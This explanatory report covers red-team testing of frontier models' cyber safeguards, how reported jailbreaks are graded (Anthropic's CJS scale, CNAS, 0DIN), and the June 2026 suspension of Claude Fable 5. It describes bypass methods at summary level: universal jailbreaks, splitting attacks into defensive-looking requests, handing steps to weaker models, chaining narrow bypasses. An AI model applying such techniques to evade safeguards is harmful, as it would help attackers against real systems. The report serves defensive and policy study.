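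OpenAI had a worse result with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In six hours of expert work, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so UK AISI couldn't verify whether the final version worked. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found. This check is necessary, but it covers only attacks OpenAI already knew about.

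UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in rounds, and OpenAI repaired them between rounds. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that some let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits. The jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each of them before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

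UK AISI could read the exact policy, the reasoning of the model that judged each conversation, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. An outside attacker, who would not have this information, would probably need longer. Giving experts this access is still sensible because the aim is to find as many faults as possible before release, and a few hours of testing with it can uncover faults that a thousand hours of testing without it would miss.

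### Tests of later models

Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1, which was released in September 2026, for about 74 hours and sent it over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic describes ten sessions in which the testers divided a task into requests that looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after the testers used a weaker model for the critical steps.

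Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If that is right, the four exploits involved little uplift.

Gray Swan also tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker trained on many red-teaming strategies. The attacker got useful information for only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, both of them dual-use. On 24 pieces of code with known flaws, it got the model to identify vulnerabilities, which the policy by then allowed, but not to write a working exploit. In Anthropic's own automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

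Franco, by contrast, found Fable 5.1 considerably easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. Rewording a request once to make it more persuasive succeeded in 7.63% of attempts, up from 0.42%. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. The results also mostly concern subjects other than cybersecurity, where attackers' success rate was 1.17%. Fable 5.1 was weakest in areas such as psychological manipulation and white-collar crime. A developer can keep its cyber classifiers strong while the model becomes easier to persuade on other subjects.

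OpenAI's published figure for GPT-6 Astra also measures the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the previous series. The classifiers still had to catch the remaining 8.5%. Astra's system card also reports new rounds of automated attacks, and OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that Astra's safeguards still blocked them. Rerunning old jailbreaks takes little effort and catches a common mistake, in which a change to the model or the classifier reopens a hole that the developer had already closed.

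## Grading a reported bypass: narrow against universal

People keep attacking a model after its release, and some report what they find. The developer then has to decide how serious a reported bypass is, even if the report contains only a few example conversations. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it wrote that AI companies had no agreed standard for which bypasses to deal with first, and that governments had none for when to act.

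### Minor, narrow harmful and universal

Anthropic sorts bypasses into three groups. Minor ones stay inside the safety margin, narrow harmful ones unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. It expects people to find many minor bypasses of its models and some narrow harmful ones. It rates narrow harmful bypasses as typically low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do little with one behaviour. It classed all the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor, including the one that led to the suspension, whose severity was disputed. That classification doesn't seem to fit the jailbreak UK AISI developed before the release, which got answers about exploiting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic may have meant only bypasses reported after the release.

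The three cases also don't cover a bypass that unlocks thousands of different requests in the safety margin but nothing beyond it. Such a bypass would be broad but harmless. Anthropic's later scale accounts for this by scoring breadth and harm separately.

### A five-step attack

Suppose a criminal with little skill wants to steal a company's customer records. They have to find a flaw in the company's website, write an exploit for it, gain administrator access, move from the website to the database, and copy the records out without being noticed. They need the model's help with all five steps. The probabilities below are invented.

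The criminal has a narrow bypass that always gets the model to write the exploit. For each of the other four steps, they have a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards some other way. Their chance of completing the attack is:

1 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

A universal bypass that opens each step 90% of the time gives a much better chance:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%

The universal bypass makes the attack about 5,900 times as likely to succeed. In a test of exploit writing alone, the narrow bypass would rank higher, because it works every time on that step and the universal one fails one time in ten.

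The gap is much smaller for short attacks. With only two steps, the narrow bypass would succeed 10% of the time and the universal one 81%, a ratio of about 8.

In the calculation, the criminal also gets only one try at each step. With up to 20 tries at each of the four closed steps, the chance of opening any one of them rises to about 88%, and the chance of completing the attack rises to about 60%, the same as for a universal bypass with one try per step. Most of those tries would be blocked, though, so a developer that watches for repeated blocks and closes the account can keep a narrow bypass from becoming more dangerous.

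The other assumption is that the steps are independent, which makes narrow bypasses look safer than they are. A disguise that works for exploit writing may well work for gaining administrator privileges too. "Narrow" often describes only what the finder has tried so far. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 at first produced only single answers, but about two days later it worked on some multi-step tasks. A developer should try the same technique on other requests before grading a bypass as narrow. CNAS similarly recommends reproducing each reported attack along with its variants.

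### When a narrow bypass is nearly as dangerous

The criminal doesn't have to get every step from the same model. If they can do some steps themselves or with other tools, the guarded model has fewer steps left to block.

| Closed steps the attacker still needs from the model | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0 | 100% |

An attacker with a narrow bypass of one model may be able to get the other steps of an attack from a different model. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, but that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A criminal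 could get the easier steps from Gemini or Grok and use a narrow bypass of Fable 5 for the step that only Fable 5 can do. The bypass adds nothing if the other model can also do that step, so a narrow bypass is most dangerous when it opens the hardest step of an attack.

Attackers can also combine narrow bypasses. In the example, each bypass that reliably opens another step makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed, and five bypasses, one for each step, open the whole attack. A developer that grades each report separately could rate all five as low and leave them unfixed, without noticing that together they are as useful for this attack as a universal bypass.

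Sometimes a single output is harmful enough to make a narrow bypass serious. In December 2021, security researchers discovered Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that Java programs used worldwide. NIST rated its severity 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024). If a bypass had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it, the attacker would have had a way into a huge number of systems, even if the bypass worked for nothing else.

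To see how much this matters, suppose that the narrow bypass opens the flaw-finding step instead of the exploit-writing step. The completed theft does 100 units of harm, and the flaw alone does 5, because the criminal can sell it. The expected harm is then:

- Narrow bypass: 5 + (0.0001 × 100) = 5.01
- Universal bypass: (0.9 × 5) + (0.59 × 100) = 63.5

The universal bypass is now about 13 times as harmful as the narrow one, down from 5,900 times with the flaw alone counted as harmless. If the flaw alone does as much harm as the theft, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

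### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for grading cyber bypasses. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

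An assessor scores the bypass on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that other tools already provide | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
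| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | A technique that is public or very easy to find |

Capability gain, or uplift, is help that other sources don't provide. It also depends on the quality of the output. If the model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs expertise to identify those three, so the bypass scores lower than one that produces only real flaws.

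Capability gain measures how much hacking skill a bypass gives the user, and ease of weaponization measures how little skill with language models the user needs. A technique that produces expert exploits after a week of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease. A prompt that anyone can paste in, but that yields only what a beginner's course teaches, would score low on capability gain and high on ease.

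The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, unless capability gain is zero. In that case the bypass gets CJS-0, however public or easy to use it is. A universal bypass can therefore get the lowest grade. "Do Anything Now" was broad, public and easy to use, but it would have been CJS-0 if early ChatGPT couldn't give attackers any hacking information beyond what they could find with a search engine.

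The provisional level is a floor. Assessors may raise it if they think the four scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The bypass has produced something serious enough to demand a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix or limit the bypass soon.
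- The bypass can be linked with other unrepaired ones, and the combination is materially worse.

Two of these reasons cover dangers described above: the single harmful output and the combination of narrow bypasses. The scale accounts less well for the remaining danger, that other tools supply the missing steps. Better tools elsewhere can only lower the capability gain score, because they raise the standard the model has to exceed. But they also make an attack easier to complete once a bypass has given the attacker the hardest step. An assessor could raise the level for this reason, since Anthropic's list is open-ended, but the draft doesn't suggest it.

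### Two published examples

Anthropic published the scale with worked examples. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the trade publication IT Brief, the example at the top level, CJS-4, is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. The prompt is broad because it works on many tasks, and it gets the top score for discoverability because it is public. It should also score high on ease, since an attacker only has to paste it in. The capability gain must be well above zero too, or the prompt could not reach the top level.

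Mitchell also gives an example of the lowest grade, CJS-0: a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. Common tutorials already contain the same material, so the capability gain is zero and the grade is CJS-0 regardless of how widely the bypass works or how many people know it.

In the Log4Shell examples, the model does the same thing each time, but the grade changes with the capability gain. In two of them, a bypass gets the model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model could have found it. The capability gain is large, so Anthropic treats the bypass as more severe. In another, a bypass gets a present-day model to find the same flaw. The flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and Anthropic grades the bypass CJS-0.

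The 2021 version also shows why the scale needs room for judgement. If the technique could find only a single vulnerability, Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth. That would lower the total for a bypass that had just exposed one of the worst flaws of the decade. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level fits this case almost exactly.

### The axes proposed by CNAS

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still suspended. They partly overlap with Anthropic's.

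| CNAS axis | From least to most serious | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many prompts in one subject; many prompts in several subjects | Breadth |
| Depth | One question and answer; a longer conversation; a long task that the model carries out as an agent | None, though ease of weaponization covers part of it |
| Unlocks | Minor or already available help; help towards severe harm that was otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
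| Diffusion | One sophisticated team; less capable groups that share methods; anyone, through a published prompt | Discoverability, with part of ease of weaponization |

Depth is the most useful addition. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 would have rated as more serious on this axis as the team extended it from single answers to longer tasks, even if the subject and the number of people who knew about it stayed the same. An assessor using Anthropic's scale could count the change under ease of weaponization, since the model was doing more of the work, but might miss it. Anthropic concentrated Fable 5's classifiers on long tasks because it thinks they cause most of the damage, so it is odd that its scale has no axis for them.

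CNAS's axes also cover every subject, whereas CJS covers only cybersecurity. A bypass that works for both hacking and biology would be near the top of the universality axis, but the biology part would not count on the CJS scale.

CNAS does not combine its axes into one number. This keeps important differences visible, such as that between a shallow jailbreak that everyone has and a deep one that only one team has. But officials can't determine from the axes alone which of the two to deal with first.

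The two proposals differ most over who should do the grading. Anthropic's draft is for developers to use, and gives them common terms for discussing bypasses with governments. CNAS wants the US government to assess each bypass, through the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for testing AI models. The two bodies would reproduce the attack and try it on models from across the industry. That would measure capability gain better than one company's tests of a few rival models, and would show whether the technique works on other companies' products.

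### Developers that grade their own products

A developer has a reason to give bypasses of its own model low grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that AI companies like to boast about how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. They also complain that companies often grade reports by unpublished criteria that differ between companies, so a finding that one developer puts in its top class may hardly interest another. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and reports that developers listen to its findings but contest their severity.

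Some reports may get no grade. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company replied only with an automated message.

The CJS scale answers part of this criticism because its criteria are public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. It also helps that assessors can only raise a level, so a company can't argue a high total down afterwards. But this rule doesn't protect the four scores that make up the total. A company that wants a low grade can give capability gain a zero, which ends the scoring.

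Outsiders can check a grade only if they know what the bypass did, and confidentiality agreements often keep that secret. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks may not disclose their findings without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Under its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. But the newer programme pays nothing, which may discourage people whose work takes weeks.

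Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that each developer publish grading criteria detailed enough for an expert in the subject to apply. Someone who disagrees with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them all by one standard and notify every affected developer. They base this idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988.

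Of these proposals, publishing how many times a company overrules the experts would probably do the most for the least effort. It needs no new institution, and a company that overruled them often would have to explain why. Gleave's organisation could gain from the larger proposal, since it does the sort of work a clearinghouse would pay for, but the point about developers' incentives doesn't depend on that proposal.

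A government grader would have interests too. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order that led to Fable 5's suspension. If CAISI had graded the bypass afterwards, Anthropic could reasonably have asked whether the agency was free to find that its own department had overreacted.

### A baseline that moves

The Log4Shell examples support measuring capability gain against the tools available at the time. Under a fixed standard, flaws that every scanner detects would stay near the top of the list for years and distract from new ones.

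Every grade needs a date because it can become outdated. A bypass that scores high in March may deserve CJS-0 in September if a rival has since released a model that does the same thing without a bypass. The discoverability score usually rises over time. A secret technique gets the lowest score until somebody posts it online, and then it gets the highest. If a developer grades a report only once, the grade could therefore be too high or too low a few months later.

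The baseline is also unclear. Anthropic mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", but doesn't say whether a rival model counts as it normally behaves or with its safeguards bypassed. Suppose that Grok 4.5 refuses to write a certain exploit but will do so after a jailbreak that costs under $300. If the jailbroken version counts, a bypass that gets Fable 5 to write the same exploit provides no capability gain, and the capable model with the weakest safeguards sets the baseline for the whole industry. If only normal behaviour counts, the exploit will be graded as new help even though any determined attacker could already buy it.

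Comparing a bypass with what jailbroken rival models already provide gives a more accurate measure of what an attacker gains. But if every developer grades that way, each can cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason to give its own bypasses a low priority. One solution is to grade bypasses this way but still require each developer to fix any that would be serious if its rivals fixed theirs.

Even with an agreed baseline, a fair comparison requires giving both models the same files, instructions and number of attempts. Finding a flaw in a million lines of code is hard, but confirming one is much easier for a model pointed to the right function. A weaker model given that hint may appear to match the stronger one even though it could not have found the flaw by itself. For the June bypass, Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If that comparison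 was fair, the capability gain was at or near zero, and the other three axes hardly matter.

### Adding unlike quantities

It isn't obvious that scores on the four axes can be added, because the axes measure different things. For example, discoverability measures how many people might learn a bypass, while capability gain measures what the bypass lets them do.

There is a reasonable defence. The risk from a bypass is roughly a product: the gain to each attacker, times the number of things they can do with it, times the share who can make it work, times the number who know about it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

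log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic "in spirit". If each point on an axis multiplies risk by the same factor, then adding points multiplies those factors together, which is what an assessor wants. This reading also explains why the scoring stops when the capability gain is zero, since the product is then zero however many people know the technique.

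Adding up the points is misleading if a point represents a larger increase in risk on one factor than on another. Publishing a secret technique might increase the number of possible attackers a thousandfold, while making a prompt somewhat easier to use might only double the share who succeed. If both changes add a similar number of points, the total will give too much weight to ease of use or too little to publication. Nobody can yet say how large these increases are, because that would require data on which bypasses attackers went on to use.

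Adding the scores also hides differences between bypasses. A bypass that scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other three axes totals 7, and so does one that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others, so both start at the same level. The first gives expert attackers something dangerous but is hard to find and use, while the second gives many more people a little help. They call for different responses, so anyone who reports a CJS level should report the four scores with it.

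Because scoring stops when capability gain is 0, a one-point disagreement on that axis can matter far more than a one-point disagreement on any other. For example, a public technique that works on the first try against many targets scores high on three other axes. Those scores count in full if the assessor scores its capability gain as 1, but the bypass drops to CJS-0 if the assessor scores it as 0. Capability gain is also the axis that takes the most testing and judgement to score.

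Without such a stop, however, the results can be worse. An older scale, in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with a weighted sum:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × output)

The first three terms of 0DIN's formula are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works, and the last term rates what it produces. A jailbreak that worked on everything but produced nothing of value would still score 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.3) = 7, but it would get CJS-0 on the CJS scale. Unlike CJS, 0DIN's formula measures how many companies' models share the weakness. This matters because users can't switch to a safer model if a technique works on every leading one.

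### Severity without context

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell, for example, scored 10. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly twenty years and know its faults. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. The US cyber-defence agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that gives more weight to circumstances.

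The main fault of CVSS is that it rates a flaw in the abstract, without measuring whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber expects the same problem with jailbreaks. A bypass poses a very different risk in a model that answers customers' questions than in one that can change a company's live systems by itself, but a scale based only on the technique would give both the same grade.

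CJS also has no axis for whether attackers are already using the bypass. Anthropic evidently thinks active use matters, because its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. Where Anthropic stores Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, it can search that traffic for the reported technique to find out whether anyone else has tried it.

The comparison with CVSS exaggerates the problem of poor ranking, though. Thousands of organisations have to decide which software flaws to repair first on their own systems, and a poor ranking wastes effort in all of them. Anthropic is the main party repairing a bypass of Fable 5, and it can change the classifier for every user at once. It needs a scale more to agree with other companies and officials on whether a particular bypass is an emergency than to sort through a long backlog.

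### Rival scales

That agreement will be hard to reach if everyone uses a different scale. Resilient Cyber calls this the worst outcome and questions whether people will trust a scale that AI companies own. It favors merging the work with that of an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, then at version 0.8, covers many kinds of AI flaw besides jailbreaks. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency, as well as the article's author.

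In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another rating system modeled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). All three resemble axes of the CJS scale. If the Forum's members adopted the system, a researcher whose jailbreak worked on several of their models could expect them all to grade it by the same criteria. The companies would still be grading their own products unless they let someone else check the scores.

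## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic began drafting its severity scale after a dispute with the US government over how serious one bypass of Fable 5 was. The government ordered export controls on the model three days after its release and lifted them 18 days later. The two sides largely agree on the dates but disagree about what the bypass could do and whether Anthropic refused to fix it. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, all of whom had reason to favor one side.

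### Release and Amazon's warning, 9–11 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming, and the government had not objected.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier dispute over a Pentagon contract, in which Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Relations improved in April, when Anthropic consulted security agencies about who should get the first Mythos model, but worsened again when it added about 50 organisations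 to a list that officials had already approved. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. This history makes it hard to tell how much the bypass contributed to the suspension.

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass, and the company promptly told Anthropic. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, whose account of the calls relies on sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking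 abilities of every leading developer's models.

In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but doesn't name them or report what they had found. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

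### The order of 12 June

On Friday morning, Bessent met the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other senior officials to decide what to do. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. Eastern call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration offered Anthropic a choice between fixing the bypass and withdrawing the models. Ninety minutes is probably too short to retrain and test a classifier, so fixing the bypass may not have been a practical option.

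Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter's main demand, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that until further notice Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

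Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick did cite a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. But he didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

Anthropic shut off both models that night, less than four days after Fable 5 became available. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m. He got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

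### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents, but a French engineer on a work visa in Seattle would have needed to be covered by a licence to use Fable 5.

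Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address or a credit card may show which country a customer is in, but not their nationality. If the company had blocked all users outside the United States, it would still have served many foreign nationals inside the country.

Business customers made the problem harder. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for affected companies, the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that many of them had built the models into internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic might see only a request from a company's software, not who had typed it. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that export controls of this kind could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

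The government may also have wanted the shutdown. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the order meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. This matches the Anthropic source's account of the 1 p.m. call, in which officials had asked for the models to be taken offline. If both accounts are right, American users did not lose Fable 5 through an oversight in the drafting.

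### The legal form of the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that section before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

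Lawyers questioned whether either power covers a chatbot. A user of Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if the provider didn't hand over the underlying technology. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. The military intelligence regulation also concerns particular countries, whereas the order applied worldwide, including to US allies.

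The government could argue that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because it makes distillation, or copying a model through its answers, possible. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument works. Under export rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a program in the form that computers run isn't a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing the program a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model one either.

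Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, most clearly for the weights. He also suggests that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, for example, equipment for cyberattacks. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole rather than any kind of answer. The government would therefore have to show that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to keep such answers from foreign users, and the two sides disagreed about that.

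No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

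### The return of the models, 26 June–1 July

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington on the weekend after the shutdown. According to Herrera and Nolan, the first talks ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place, though by Thursday there were reports of a deal in the making.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the order in a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter didn't lift the licence requirement for Fable 5.

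The government had therefore released the less safeguarded model first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the models. The approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, and the government knew who they were. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended much more on its classifiers.

By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, after about 19 days offline. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

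### What the Amazon researchers found

In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but then did repair work that exposed the code's vulnerabilities. Amazon has not published the report, so this description comes from people who have read it or discussed it with those involved.

The fullest public account is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If that was all they tested, they already knew about every flaw, and their report doesn't show Fable 5 finding an unknown weakness in real software. Press coverage at the time made the bypass sound much more dangerous. According to Mayer Brown's summary of that coverage, the bypass unlocked the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws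 and write working exploits.

In the most worrying case, Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how someone could exploit a vulnerability, as Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) similarly reports, citing people familiar with Amazon's concerns, that Amazon was worried about "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams often use these programs when they repair flaws.

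Anthropic's statement of 12 June did not mention the exploit code. It said that Anthropic had seen the technique used to identify a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that none of the bypasses disclosed to the company had led to a harmful result. Anthropic may have learned of the code only later, when it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, but by 12 June it had already read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anyone who relied on the statement would have underestimated what Amazon had found.

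The exploit code also casts some doubt on Anthropic's claim that the bypass stayed within the safety margin. The company's cyber policy lists exploit writing as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers should block. Anthropic says this was a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. Whether that is right depends on what the code did. A script that crashes an unpatched program is a normal way to check that a patch works, while a script that takes control of the program is close to a weapon. The public accounts don't make clear which kind it was.

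### What weaker models could do

Anthropic tried the same problems on less capable models, including its own older models, models from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that no US order could withdraw.

| Result in Amazon's report | Weaker models that matched it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Finding the vulnerabilities | "Many" models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
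| Producing the one exploit demonstration | Every model tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

Even Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, could produce the demonstration. If the comparison was fair, these particular results gave an attacker no uplift. Anthropic also reported on 12 June that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass. It did not publish the instructions each model received or the number of attempts, so outsiders can't check whether the comparison was fair.

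Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the controls. It states that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could replicate the abilities in the original research. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report, which makes their signatures weaker evidence, though Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute.

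A more basic limit of the comparison is that the flaws were easy to find. It therefore doesn't show whether Amazon's technique would have got Fable 5 to find difficult flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, which is what matters for security. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it describes no test on harder code.

This may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic judged the bypass by what Amazon had obtained with it, while officials seem to have worried about what someone else could obtain. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none of them surpassed the standard Mythos had set. On that view, Haiku 4.5's ability to pass the same easy test matters little.

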